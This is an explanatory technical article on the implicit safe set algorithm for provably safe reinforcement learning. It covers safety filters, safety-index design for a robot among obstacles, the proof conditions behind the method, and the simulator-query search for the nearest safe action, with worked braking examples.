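# Implicit safe set algorithms for provably safe reinforcement learning

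## Hard safety constraints and action filters in reinforcement learning

The implicit safe set algorithm (ISSA) is a method for keeping a robot from breaking a safety rule while it learns a task by trial and error. It checks each command from the robot's learning program before the motors carry it out, and replaces a dangerous command with a safe one close to it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the method, and Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) give its definitive description in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They prove, under a list of assumptions, that a robot moving on a flat surface among obstacles will never collide if it starts in a suitable state. ISSA needs only a simulator, or another program that returns the robot's next state, whereas older methods with proofs of this kind need the robot's equations of motion.

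### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a robot is in some state x at each time step, described by a list of numbers such as its position, heading and speed. A policy, usually a neural network, maps the state to an action u. The robot carries out the action, enters a new state and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards weighted somewhat less. In continuous control, actions are real numbers instead of choices from a small set of options. For the simple wheeled robot in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, an action is a pair of numbers between −10 and 10, one for driving and one for turning.

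The policy can only find good actions through exploration, which means trying actions whose results are not yet known. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a policy usually starts from random parameters, so its first actions are unpredictable and often unsafe.

### Average limits and hard constraints

The most common way to add safety to reinforcement learning is to give each step a cost as well as a reward, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and to require that the expected total cost stay below a limit d. This is a soft constraint. A delivery robot with a limit of one collision per hundred trips still meets it if it hits a person on one of those trips. A hard constraint must hold at every time step. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot arm holding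 a glass, which may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A single early release breaks the glass, even if every other release is safe.

In theory, setting the cost limit d to zero turns the soft constraint into a hard one. Costs are never negative, so an expected total of zero means that violations have probability zero. In practice, when Zhao and colleagues set the limit to zero for two standard methods, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization, both kept violating the constraint because of how such methods learn.

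A Lagrangian method looks for a policy π that maximizes

J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d),

where J is the expected reward, J_C the expected cost and λ ≥ 0 a weight on the cost. The method adjusts λ as training goes on: up when the measured cost exceeds d, down when it falls below. For the measured cost to exceed zero, the robot must already have hit something. A fixed penalty for collisions has the same defect, since the penalty reaches the policy only through collisions that took place. Zhao and colleagues call these "posterior" measures, and contrast them with "prior" measures that keep the robot out of unsafe states in the first place.

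Learning a separate predictor of danger has the same problem. In their review *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) discuss "safety critics", neural networks that estimate the risk of failure from a signal that is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise. Such a critic learns slowly because it learns only from failures, which are rare in the data. Hsu, Hu and Fisac consider this impractical for learning on a real robot when no high-fidelity simulator is available.

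The 2023 survey distinguishes methods that are safe once training has converged from methods that are safe throughout training, and notes that the first kind can learn more efficiently because their exploration is unrestricted. Soft methods may therefore be the better choice for a robot that trains entirely in simulation and can tolerate a rare failure afterwards.

### Safety filters

A safety filter decides whether the robot may carry out the action its policy proposes, called the nominal action. Hsu and colleagues divide every such filter into a monitor, which checks whether the nominal action is dangerous, and an intervention, which changes or replaces the action if it is. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for robots, explains that a filter is useful even when the policy has trained under a cost limit, because a constraint on expected cost cannot guarantee that any individual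 action is safe.

The filter does not depend on the task, and it allows the policy to be trained without accounting for safety. In effect, the policy controls a robot that cannot crash, whatever command it receives. Hsu and colleagues show that this separation need not reduce performance. If the filter blocks only actions that would take the robot out of the set of all states from which it can stay safe forever, then a policy trained behind the filter without regard for safety can perform as well as the best safe policy.

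For most real robots, nobody can compute the set that ideal filter relies on, so practical filters use a smaller set and block some safe actions. At the extreme, a filter that never lets the robot move is perfectly safe, but Hsu and colleagues note that some customers might return the product. How much this caution hinders learning is an empirical question, and recent evidence is encouraging. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained policies behind filters on a set of simulated robot tasks. They saw no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training. They recommend using the most permissive safety filter available.

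According to *Physical AI*, a filter also needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the robot can physically perform, and a fallback for when the filter's computation fails. A filter therefore moves the safety problem from a large neural network that nobody can inspect to a smaller component whose assumptions an engineer can write down.

### Why "not colliding now" is not enough

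The user of ISSA first defines the set of acceptable states, called the specified safe set, as all states x where φ0(x) ≤ 0 for a chosen function φ0. For a robot among obstacles, Zhao and colleagues take φ0 to be d_min − d, where d is the distance between the centers of the robot and the obstacle, and d_min is at least the sum of their radii. With several obstacles, φ0 is the largest of these values, so the most threatening obstacle determines whether the state is acceptable.

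It is tempting to let the filter enforce exactly this condition, by refusing any action that would make φ0 positive at the next step. A robot driving straight at an obstacle shows what goes wrong. Let its top speed be 1 m/s, a round number for illustration, and its maximum braking 2.5 m/s², the acceleration limit of the simulated wheeled robot in the ISSA experiments. Write g for the gap, the distance it can still travel before φ0 reaches zero. A robot braking from speed v at 2.5 m/s² stops after v/2.5 seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers

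v² / (2 · 2.5) = v²/5 meters.

From top speed the stopping distance is 0.2 m. From half speed it is 0.05 m, a quarter as much.

If the robot is 0.15 m from the obstacle and moving at 0.5 m/s, it can brake and stop with 0.1 m to spare. At 1 m/s, it hits the obstacle 0.2 seconds later at 0.5 m/s, even under full braking. The position and the value of φ0 are the same in both cases, with φ0 well below zero, even though only the first state is safe.

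A filter that checks only whether the next position is a collision intervenes far too late. At top speed, the robot travels 0.01 m in a hundredth of a second, so a filter that checks that far ahead first rejects an action when the gap is about 0.01 m. Full braking from there reduces the impact speed by less than 3%.

A filter that plans several steps ahead can still fail if its horizon is too short. Yang and colleagues simulated an emergency-braking task with a controller that planned five steps ahead and had no special condition on the last step. The controller pursued its objective until the danger came within those five steps, and by then it could not avoid the violation even by braking as hard as it could. An action that violates no constraint now can lead to a state from which no later action prevents failure, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats as the fundamental problem of safety-critical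 control.

The acceptable states therefore fall into two groups. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) plots this division on a chart of position against speed, for a vehicle on a straight line with maximum braking of 5 m/s². A curve separates the states from which the vehicle can still stop from those that end in a collision. For the robot here, the curve is g = v²/5. With the vehicle's stronger brakes, it would be g = v²/10, and the robot would stop from 1 m/s in 0.1 m.

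### Forward invariance and finite-time convergence

The filter needs a set of states that the robot can stay inside. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. Whether a set is forward invariant depends on how the robot acts, so the filter must choose actions that make some useful set forward invariant. The specified safe set as a whole cannot be forward invariant because it contains states like the one above, where the robot is 0.15 m from the obstacle at full speed.

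For the straight-line robot, a suitable set is all states with m ≥ 0, where the margin m = g − v²/5 is the gap minus the stopping distance. If the robot brakes fully for t seconds without yet coming to rest, its speed falls to v − 2.5t and its gap shrinks to g − vt + 1.25t². Its new stopping distance is (v − 2.5t)²/5 = v²/5 − vt + 1.25t². Subtracting this from the new gap gives g − v²/5, so full braking leaves the margin unchanged. A robot with m ≥ 0 can therefore always keep m ≥ 0, and its gap then stays at or above zero because the stopping distance is never negative.

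This gives a working filter for one robot on one line. Before each action, the filter computes the margin that the action would leave. It lets the action pass if the margin is zero or more, and brakes if it would be negative. The filter therefore interferes only near the edge of the set and leaves the policy unrestricted elsewhere. Hess and colleagues note that in continuous time only the edge matters, because by Nagumo's theorem, a classical result, a set is forward invariant if the motion at its boundary never points outward.

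ISSA does the same job for robots that can also turn and that move among several obstacles. Instead of the margin, it uses a safety index φ, a score for each state that depends on approach speed as well as distance. The filter keeps the robot in the invariant safe set, the states where both φ0(x) ≤ 0 and φ(x) ≤ 0. Zhao and colleagues say that the specified safe set captures "static safety" and that forward invariance captures "dynamic safety".

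Forward invariance applies only to a robot that starts inside the safe set. For a robot that starts outside it, "Implicit safe set algorithms for provably safe reinforcement learning" proves a second property, finite-time convergence, which means that the system reaches the set within a bounded time. This limits how long a violation can last but does not prevent one. For example, the robot 0.15 m from the obstacle at 1 m/s is outside the invariant safe set. If the obstacle is a solid pillar, the robot will hit it whatever the filter does. If the obstacle is a marked zone on the floor that the robot is supposed to avoid, full braking stops the robot 0.05 m past the edge, and convergence means that it then drives out again.

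### What "implicit" and "model-free" mean

The braking filter relied on a formula for the stopping distance, which came from knowing how the robot moves. Most filters with proofs depend on such knowledge. They typically require "control-affine" equations, in which the action enters linearly, because the safe actions then lie on one side of a flat boundary and a standard optimization routine can find the one nearest to the nominal action. Such equations may not be available for a robot with many joints simulated by a large physics engine.

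ISSA assumes less, requiring only a function f that gives the next state f(x, u) when the robot takes action u in state x. The function can be a physics simulator or a neural network trained to predict the robot's motion. In the experiments, the filter runs the simulator forward with a candidate action, records the resulting state and then resets the simulator. "Implicit" in the algorithm's name means that f is a black box, which can be evaluated for a given state and action but whose equations are not available. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on filters, uses the word differently, for a monitor that simulates the future path of a backup controller, whether or not the equations are known.

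The ISSA papers also describe the method as "model-free", which is more likely to mislead. In reinforcement learning, the term usually describes methods that learn from experience without any means of predicting the next state. ISSA has such a means and uses it repeatedly for every action it corrects, but it does not use an analytical model. The 2023 survey by Zhao and colleagues, which shares authors with the ISSA papers, states the method's assumption more plainly as "black-box system dynamics (digital twins)", where a digital twin is a detailed simulator of one particular machine. The proofs assume that the robot moves as f predicts, and the journal paper does not address how accurate f is.

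A safety filter is useful even when a good simulator lets the robot crash harmlessly during training, because training eventually ends or moves to hardware. A policy trained under a soft constraint then offers good average safety at best, whereas a filter can keep checking every action as long as f remains available and fast enough to query.

The basic design comes from the safe set algorithm, which Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka published in 2014 for robots with known control-affine equations. Zhao, He and Liu (2022) extended it to black-box dynamics in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, a paper for the 2021 Conference on Robot Learning that assumed almost no time passes between control steps. Zhao, He and colleagues (2024) addressed longer time steps in a preprint, *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and a revised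 version appeared under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in December 2025.

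## The safety index: scoring states so that a safe action always exists

The braking filter worked because the straight-line robot could always keep its margin m from falling by braking fully. A safety index φ needs a similar property, except that a low φ means a safe state. Whenever φ reaches zero, some action within the robot's limits must keep it from rising. In ISSA, an engineer chooses φ before training starts, using a few bounds on the robot's speed and acceleration instead of its equations of motion.

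### The safe set algorithm

Liu and Tomizuka developed the 2014 safe set algorithm for robots that share a workspace with people. *Designing Robot Behavior in Human-Robot Interactions* (Liu, 2017) lists three conditions that a safety index φ must meet. Its rate of change over time, written φ̇, must exist in every state. The robot's action must influence φ̇ directly. Finally, always picking actions with φ̇ < 0 when φ ≥ 0 must keep a robot that starts in the specified safe set inside that set.

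The condition on influence rules out the obvious candidate, φ0 = d_min − d. Its rate of change is the speed at which the robot approaches the obstacle, and a robot that controls its acceleration cannot alter its speed instantly. Liu's remedy is to add the rate of change of φ0 to the index, and if necessary the rate of change of that, until the action has a direct effect on φ̇. Zhao and colleagues write the general form as

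φ = φ0* + k1·φ̇0 + … + kr·φ0^(r),

where φ0^(r) is the result of differentiating φ0 r times. The function φ0* is negative or zero in exactly the same states as φ0, but it can rise more or less steeply near the edge of the specified safe set.

The constants k1 to kr must make every root of 1 + k1·s + … + kr·s^r = 0 a negative real number. With only one added term and φ0* = φ0, the root is −1/k1, so any positive k1 will do. The condition φ ≤ 0 then becomes φ̇0 ≤ −φ0/k1. If k1 is 0.5 seconds, a robot 0.5 m from the edge may approach it at no more than 1 m/s, and a robot 0.1 m from the edge at no more than 0.2 m/s. The permitted speed falls to zero at the edge, so the robot cannot overshoot. Complex roots would let φ0 oscillate, which could take it above zero.

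Liu and Tomizuka proved that an index of this kind exists for every specified safe set with a smooth φ0. Their proof that a suitable action always exists allows actions of any size, including ones too large for real motors. *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots* (Liu and Tomizuka, 2018) therefore adds the requirement that some action within the motors' limits must make φ̇ negative whenever φ = 0. Its example is a two-joint robot arm working next to a person's hand. The index is D − d² − k·ḋ, where d is the distance from the hand to the nearest point of the arm and D is somewhat larger than d_min². In Liu's simulations with an index of this form, the arm backed away when a person approached at high speed, and again when the person changed course unexpectedly.

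### How control barrier functions differ

Control barrier functions are closely related to safety indices. *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields for Obstacle Avoidance* (2020) describes them using a function h that is positive in safe states. For h to be a control barrier function, the robot must have, in every state, some action that satisfies a condition on ḣ. As with a safety index, an engineer must therefore design h so that a safe action always exists.

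The two methods differ in what they require of the action. With φ = −h, and with positive constants η and λ, the conditions are:

- Safe set algorithm: φ̇ ≤ −η when φ ≥ 0, and no restriction when φ < 0.
- Control barrier function: φ̇ ≤ −λ·φ in every state.

Suppose λ is 1 per second and φ is −0.1. The barrier condition lets φ rise by at most 0.1 per second, while the safe set algorithm lets it rise at any rate. A barrier filter may therefore make small corrections to actions well inside the safe region, whereas the safe set algorithm makes none until φ reaches zero and then makes larger ones.

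Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, compared the safe set algorithm with the barrier condition on simulated robots, from a simple ball to an arm with four joints, that had to reach a series of goals near a moving human. Neither method was better throughout. By their analysis, the safe set algorithm reduces performance less when the index has little caution built in, because it intervenes late and seldom. The barrier condition reduces performance less when the index is very cautious, because most of its corrections are minor. Wei and Liu also tried a hybrid that applies the barrier condition only where φ ≥ 0, and it gave the best results on the vast majority of their tests. Liu and Tomizuka point out that with any rule that switches on at φ = 0, a robot acting in discrete steps may oscillate around the switching point.

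ISSA follows the safe set algorithm, so a policy in training can explore freely wherever φ is well below zero. Because the filter works in discrete time steps, it replaces the condition on φ̇ with a condition on the next state. An action u is safe in state x if φ(f(x, u)) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0}.

### Why known equations make the correction easy

Once the index is fixed, the filter must find the safe action closest to the nominal one. This is straightforward if the robot has control-affine dynamics with known equations, which have the form ẋ = A(x) + B(x)·u. By the chain rule,

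φ̇ = ∇φ·A(x) + ∇φ·B(x)·u,

where ∇φ lists how fast φ changes with each component of the state. In any given state, the first term is a number and the factor in front of u is a fixed vector L. The condition on φ̇ then becomes L·u ≤ S for some number S. Liu splits S into a safety margin, a correction for the motion of nearby people and a correction for the robot's own inertia.

If an action consists of two numbers, L·u = S is a straight line across the plane of actions, which is the flat boundary from the previous section. Finding the nearest safe action is then a quadratic program, meaning that it minimizes a squared distance subject to linear inequalities. *Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space* (2023) notes that safety indices often lead to programs of this kind. When the motor limits do not get in the way, there is even a formula. An unsafe nominal action u_nom becomes

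u = u_nom − ((L·u_nom − S) / |L|²)·L,

which moves it straight towards the line and stops there.

With black-box dynamics, the filter cannot compute L or S and can only test one action at a time. If the action does not enter the dynamics linearly, the safe actions may also have a curved boundary, which a single measured slope would not locate. ISSA must therefore search for the boundary by trial. Without equations, the engineer designing the index also has no formula for φ̇ with which to check that a safe action exists.

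### The index for a robot among obstacles

For a robot on a flat surface, Zhao and colleagues give each obstacle i its own index,

φ_i = σ + d_min^n − d_i^n − k·ḋ_i,

and take φ to be the largest φ_i. Here d_i is the center-to-center distance, as in φ0, and σ, n and k are positive constants that are the same for every obstacle. With n = 2 this is the robot-arm index again, with D = σ + d_min².

The term d_min^n − d_i^n measures closeness and is negative outside the forbidden circle and positive inside it, whatever the value of n. The last term, −k·ḋ_i, accounts for speed. When the robot approaches the obstacle, ḋ_i is negative, so this term adds k times the approach speed to the index. A robot that moves away gets a lower score than one standing still at the same spot. The constant σ is a margin that raises every score by the same amount, so with n = 1 a stationary robot must stay at least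 σ outside the forbidden circle.

When n = 1 and σ is negligible, k is the minimum allowed time to collision, in seconds. For a robot heading straight at the obstacle with speed v and gap g, φ = k·v − g, so φ ≤ 0 means g/v ≥ k, where g/v is the time until a collision at the current speed. A larger k therefore makes the filter intervene earlier.

The exponent n changes how the permitted approach speed depends on distance. Zhao and colleagues describe a larger n as "strict when close, permissive when far". For example, if d_min is 1 m, the settings n = 1, k = 1 and n = 2, k = 3 both allow an approach speed of 1 m/s at a distance of 2 m. At 1.1 m, the first allows 0.1 m/s and the second about 0.07 m/s. At 3 m, the first allows 2 m/s and the second about 2.7 m/s.

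### Choosing k: the three cases of the proof

The constants must leave the robot a safe action in every state. Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Overview* calls this kind of design problem safety index synthesis and traces the work back to the algorithm of 2014. For the planar robot, Zhao and colleagues set η = 0 and require

n·(σ + d_min^n + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ −a_min / v_max.

Here v_max is the robot's highest speed relative to an obstacle, and a_min is its strongest braking, written as a negative acceleration. The engineer picks n first and then raises k until the inequality holds. k must be larger for robots that are faster or have weaker brakes.

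Proposition 1 of the paper states that this rule always leaves at least one safe action. The proof assumes that the time between control steps is close to zero and that at most one obstacle at a time has φ_i ≥ 0. It also assumes that the robot's acceleration a and turning rate w relative to the obstacle lie within fixed bounds that include zero, and that for each combination of a and w within those bounds, some action produces it. These assumptions let the proof use a and w directly, without any knowledge of how the motors produce them.

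Take a single obstacle, and let α be the angle between the robot's heading and the direction to the obstacle. The distance then changes at the rate ḋ = −v·cos α. Differentiating once more gives

d̈ = −a·cos α + v·w·sin α,

so the robot can influence d̈ by braking and by turning. When φ ≥ 0, an action is safe if φ̇ = −n·d^(n−1)·ḋ − k·d̈ is at most zero. Substituting the two expressions turns this into

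k·(−a·cos α + v·w·sin α) ≥ n·d^(n−1)·v·cos α.

The proof then checks that some a and w satisfy this inequality in each of three cases.

If v = 0, the robot is at rest relative to the obstacle. Choosing a = 0 makes both sides zero, so the robot can stay where it is.

If v > 0 and cos α ≤ 0, the robot is moving away from the obstacle or passing it sideways. With a = 0 and w = 0, the left side is zero and the right side is zero or negative, so the robot can keep moving as before.

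If v > 0 and cos α > 0, the robot is getting closer. Dividing both sides by k·v·cos α gives

−a/v + w·tan α ≥ n·d^(n−1)/k.

The best response is to brake as hard as possible (a = a_min) and turn away from the obstacle. Turning contributes nothing when α = 0, because a robot heading straight at the center of a circle gains no distance at first by rotating. Braking contributes −a_min/v, which is smallest at top speed. The left side therefore reaches its minimum, −a_min/v_max, when the robot drives straight at the obstacle at v_max.

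For n > 1, the right side increases with distance, so it is largest when the robot is as far away as it can be with φ still at or above zero. From the definition of φ, that distance satisfies d^n = σ + d_min^n + k·v·cos α, which is greatest when the robot is again at top speed and heading straight for the obstacle. Substituting this distance into n·d^(n−1)/k gives the left side of the design rule. The same state is the worst case for both sides of the inequality, so the rule is exactly the condition for a safe action to exist in that state, and a smaller k would leave the robot without one. This step requires n to be at least 1, as it is in all the paper's examples. When n = 1, the right side does not depend on distance.

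### Several obstacles

With several obstacles, the filter must keep the largest φ_i from rising above its limit. Suppose obstacle j has φ_j ≥ 0. By assumption, all the others have φ_i < 0. Speeds and accelerations are bounded, which limits how fast each φ_i can change, so no action can raise any of the others to zero within a vanishingly short time step. The safe actions for the whole scene are therefore the same as those for obstacle j alone, and the three cases show that at least one exists. If no obstacle has φ_i ≥ 0, every action is safe.

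The assumption of a single critical obstacle rules out a conflict that the rule for k cannot resolve. A robot with a wall ahead and a cart catching up from behind may have to brake hard to avoid the wall, but slowing down would let the cart hit it. There would be a safe action for either obstacle alone, but no action is safe for both.

### From a safe action to a safe robot

ISSA makes the invariant safe set forward invariant (Theorem 1). The proof combines Proposition 1 with Proposition 2, under which ISSA finds a safe action in a finite number of steps whenever one exists. At each time step, the filter therefore carries out an action for which φ(f(x, u)) ≤ max{φ(x), 0}. If φ is at or below zero now, it remains so at every later step.

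The condition φ ≤ 0 does not by itself rule out a collision, because a robot inside an obstacle can also satisfy it. Suppose a robot is 0.1 m inside a forbidden floor zone and driving out at 0.5 m/s. With n = 1, k = 0.4 and a very small σ, its index is about 0.1 − 0.4·0.5 = −0.1, even though it is still in the zone. The proof must therefore show that a robot starting outside the zone cannot reach such a state.

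To violate φ0 ≤ 0, the robot would have to pass through d_i = d_min. At that distance, φ_i ≤ 0 reduces to σ − k·ḋ_i ≤ 0, which means ḋ_i ≥ σ/k. Since σ and k are positive, the distance is increasing, so the robot cannot cross inward. If the robot is still farther away than d_min, it cannot cross that boundary within a vanishingly short time step. A robot that starts with φ0 ≤ 0 and φ ≤ 0 therefore always satisfies both conditions.

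The theorem does not guarantee finite-time convergence. With η = 0, a robot with φ > 0 only has to keep φ from rising, so it could hold φ at a positive value forever. The version of ISSA for longer time steps uses a positive η for this reason.

### The straight-line robot again

The robot from the previous section has a top speed of 1 m/s and brakes at up to 2.5 m/s². With n = 1, the exponent in the design rule is zero, so σ and d_min disappear and the rule becomes 1/k ≤ 2.5/1. The smallest allowed k is therefore 0.4 seconds, which is the time the robot needs to stop from top speed. The rule thus keeps the robot at least one full braking time away from a collision.

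With σ close to zero, φ = k·v − g. The gap g shrinks at speed v, so φ̇ = v + k·a, where a is the acceleration towards the obstacle. On the boundary φ = 0, a safe action must satisfy a ≤ −v/k. The table shows this limit at top speed.

| k (seconds) | Gap at which φ = 0 | Safe accelerations there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 m | none |
| 0.4 | 0.4 m | −2.5 m/s² only |
| 0.5 | 0.5 m | −2.5 to −2 m/s² |
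| 1 | 1 m | −2.5 to −1 m/s² |

In the row for k = 0.3, the robot can avoid a crash even though the set of safe actions is empty. It needs 0.2 m to stop from top speed, and the obstacle is 0.3 m away. Under full braking, φ rises to about 0.01 after a tenth of a second and falls back to zero after another tenth, and the robot stops 0.1 m short of the obstacle. But the guarantee requires that φ never rise above zero, and with this k the filter has no action that achieves that.

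A permissible k makes the index more cautious than the physics requires. With k = 0.4, the required gap is 0.4 m at top speed, twice the stopping distance, and 0.2 m at half speed, four times the stopping distance. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s with a gap of 0.15 m is therefore outside the invariant safe set, even though it could easily stop in time. The exact margin m would include this state, but its formula depends on knowing how the robot brakes at every speed, while the design rule uses only v_max and a_min.

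A larger n does not reduce this caution. With n = 2 and d_min = 0.15 m, the rule requires k to be at least 0.66 (now in meter-seconds, since the distance term is squared), and the gap at top speed grows from 0.4 m to about 0.68 m. At a gap of 0.4 m, the robot may approach at only 0.42 m/s, where n = 1 allowed full speed. A larger n is more permissive at long range when k is fixed, or when two settings are matched at some distance as in the earlier example. But once k is large enough to satisfy the rule, any n above 1 is stricter for this robot than n = 1 at every distance where the index limits its speed. This is because the required distance then rises with speed most steeply at low speeds, and the rule ensures that even at top speed it rises at least as steeply as with n = 1 and k = 0.4.

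Zhao and colleagues used n = 1 in their main experiments, with k = 0.375 for obstacles of size 0.05 and k = 0.5 for obstacles of size 0.15. With braking of 2.5 m/s², these values satisfy the rule for relative speeds up to about 0.94 m/s and 1.25 m/s, respectively. Since d_min has no effect on the rule when n = 1, obstacle size alone does not require a different k.

### More safe actions, less reward

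Zhao and colleagues directly tested how the index affects the set of safe actions. They picked a random state with φ > 0 for the simulated wheeled robot and drew a map of its actions, with driving on one axis and turning on the other. For each action, they computed how much φ would change in the next step and colored increases red and decreases blue.

The first index used, σ + d_min − d, depends only on distance and corresponds to the default cost in Safety Gym, the test environment. With this index, the map was red everywhere, meaning the robot had no safe action. This fits the condition that the action must influence φ̇. The robot was approaching the obstacle, and neither braking nor steering could make it move away within one short step.

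They then used the full index with n = 2 and k set to 0.25, 0.75, 2 and 5. The blue area grew with k because, by the inequality from the proof, a safe action for an approaching robot needs d̈ ≥ n·d^(n−1)·v·cos α / k, and the right side shrinks as k grows. But the right side stays positive, so even a very large k does not make it safe to approach faster. The maps illustrate the rule more than they test it, because they show a single state and the rule concerns the worst state.

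In a second experiment, which tested different values of k, the robot learned to drive to goals among four hazard zones of size 0.15. Its average reward fell as k increased, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to more conservative control.

The two results are consistent, even though a filter that accepts more actions might be expected to interfere less. The maps hold the state fixed, but k also determines in how many states the filter has to check actions. In the table above, raising k from 0.4 to 1 turns the single safe acceleration at top speed into a wide interval, so the robot can slow down much more gently, but it has to start 1 m from the obstacle instead of 0.4 m. If the robot drives at top speed until φ reaches zero and then brakes only as much as the filter requires, it takes about 1.4 seconds with k = 0.4 and 3 seconds with k = 1 to get from 1 m away to within 0.05 m of the edge.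 These delays accumulate in a task that rewards progress towards a goal among hazards.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the best k is the smallest one that leaves a safe action in every state, which the design rule gives. This is the right choice for reward if the bounds are exact, but it leaves no margin for error. With k = 0.4, the straight-line robot at top speed has one safe acceleration, and if its brakes deliver 2.4 m/s² instead of 2.5, it has none. The proof that the search succeeds also assumes that the set of safe actions contains a small cube, with some width in every direction, and a single acceleration has no width. A k slightly above the minimum avoids both problems. With k = 0.5, the robot has a usable interval of accelerations, and the same approach takes only modestly longer, about 1.7 seconds.

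## Finding the nearest safe action by querying a simulator

The rule for k ensures that a safe action exists, but the filter still has to find one. If simulating the nominal action for one time step shows that it is unsafe, ISSA looks for the action u within the motor limits that

minimizes |u − u_nom|²
subject to φ(f(x, u)) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0}.

The distance combines all components of the action. For the wheeled robot, changing the driving command by 3 and the turning command by 4 is a correction of length 5. A small correction usually disturbs the task little, but the distance doesn't depend on reward. Two safe actions can be equally close to the nominal one even if only one steers the robot around the obstacle on the side where the goal is.

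When the nominal action u_nom is unsafe, the nearest safe action always lies on the boundary of the set of safe actions. If it had only safe actions around it, a tiny step towards u_nom would give a closer safe action, so it would not be the nearest. This argument works for a set of any shape, including one with a curved boundary or several separate pieces. ISSA can therefore limit its search to boundary points.

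### The line search

AdamBA looks for the boundary along straight lines that start at the nominal action. It has four steps:

1. Draw n random directions in the space of actions. Zhao and colleagues call them "unit gradient vectors", but AdamBA does not compute any gradients.
2. Along each direction, move a distance β away from the nominal action and query the simulator. As long as the result is unsafe, double the step and move again, so that the tested actions lie at distances β, 3β, 7β, 15β and so on. Drop the direction if it leaves the motor limits.
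3. Once an action is safe, the boundary lies between it and the last unsafe one. Test the midpoint, keep the half that still has one safe and one unsafe end, and repeat until the ends are less than a tolerance ε apart. This is the bisection method.
4. Return the safe end.

The "momentum" in AdamBA's name refers to doubling the steps. The simulator has already tested the returned action, so a coarse tolerance cannot make that action unsafe, though it can make the correction slightly larger than necessary. Halving the tolerance ε takes only about one more query per direction.

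In this example, the straight-line robot from the previous section moves at 0.9 m/s, with k = 0.5 and φ = 0. The safe accelerations run from −2.5 to −1.8 m/s². The policy outputs +1, and the search uses a first step of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.05. Because the action has one dimension, there are only two directions to search, and the search finds no safe action in the direction of higher acceleration. The search towards stronger braking goes as follows.

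| Query | Acceleration (m/s²) | Result | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | unsafe | |
| 2 | −0.5 | unsafe | |
| 3 | −2.5 | safe | −0.5 and −2.5 |
| 4 | −1.5 | unsafe | −1.5 and −2.5 |
| 5 | −2 | safe | −1.5 and −2 |
| 6 | −1.75 | unsafe | −1.75 and −2 |
| 7 | −1.875 | safe | −1.75 and −1.875 |
| 8 | −1.8125 | safe | −1.75 and −1.8125 |
| 9 | −1.78125 | unsafe | −1.78125 and −1.8125 |

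After nine queries, AdamBA returns −1.8125, which brakes 0.0125 m/s² harder than necessary.

If the first step is too short, the search wastes queries on doubling, and if it is too long, the search overshoots and needs more bisection. Zhao and colleagues recommend a first step of 5–10% of the "state-space scale", although the steps are taken in the space of actions, and a tolerance that matches the resolution of the motors. Their printed pseudocode never resets the doubled step before the next direction, so if it were followed literally, later directions would start with ever longer steps and soon leave the motor limits. An implementation should reset the step size β for each direction, which is also necessary for running the directions in parallel, as the paper proposes.

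### When the line search misses

In its first phase, ISSA runs AdamBA from the nominal action and picks the closest safe action it finds. This phase can fail even when safe actions exist, because no random direction points at them or the doubled steps jump over them.

In the straight-line robot example, the search can easily jump over the safe accelerations, which lie between −1.8 and −2.5. With a first step of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the search from +1 tests 0.7, 0.1 and −1.1, all unsafe. The next step, to −3.5, exceeds the robot's braking limit, so AdamBA drops that direction without testing any safe acceleration. The accelerations from −2.5 to 2.5 span 5 m/s², so the recommended first step is between 0.25 and 0.5, but any value from 0.25 to just below 0.4 fails in this state.

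In its second phase, ISSA then tests a grid of actions across the whole range, with finer and finer spacing, until it finds one safe action, called the anchor. It runs AdamBA from the nominal action towards the anchor, with a first step of a quarter of the distance between them. If this search finds nothing, ISSA runs AdamBA from the anchor towards the nominal action, with the same first step.

The return search cannot fail, because it starts from a safe anchor and its first step lands on a point already known to be unsafe. The outward search tests the points one quarter and three quarters of the way to the anchor, and if it finds nothing, both are unsafe. The return search steps first to the three-quarter point, and ISSA then finds the boundary by bisecting between that point and the anchor.

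For the straight-line robot, suppose the first grid is −2.5, 0 and 2.5. The anchor is −2.5, which is 3.5 away from the nominal action of +1, so the first step is 0.875. The outward search tests 0.125 and −1.625, finds both unsafe and then leaves the permitted range. The return search starts at −2.5, tests −1.625 again and reaches about −1.816 after five bisections.

Bisecting directly between the nominal action and the anchor would also have worked, because the nominal action is unsafe and the anchor is safe. But the outward search starts near the nominal action, so when the line crosses several separate safe regions, it may find a closer one than the anchor's.

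### Does the search always succeed?

According to Proposition 2, ISSA always finds a safe action in finitely many steps if one exists. Most of the proof is straightforward. Doubling ends because the range of actions is bounded, bisection ends because the interval halves each time, and the return search always succeeds once there is an anchor. The difficult part is showing that the grid search finds an anchor.

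This step relies on the small cube, or box, of safe actions mentioned in the previous section, because any grid with a spacing smaller than the box must have a point inside it. A nonempty set of safe actions need not contain such a box, although Zhao and colleagues infer that it does. For example, the straight-line robot has only one safe acceleration at the smallest permitted k, and a grid of any spacing can miss a single point. The paper requires the specified safe set to be "regular", which rules out isolated points, but this condition restricts states, not the actions available in them.

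In this example, a grid that includes the motor limits would still find the safe action, because full braking lies at the end of the range. The proof does not use this fact, which may not hold for a robot that brakes hardest with a combination of commands in the middle of their ranges.

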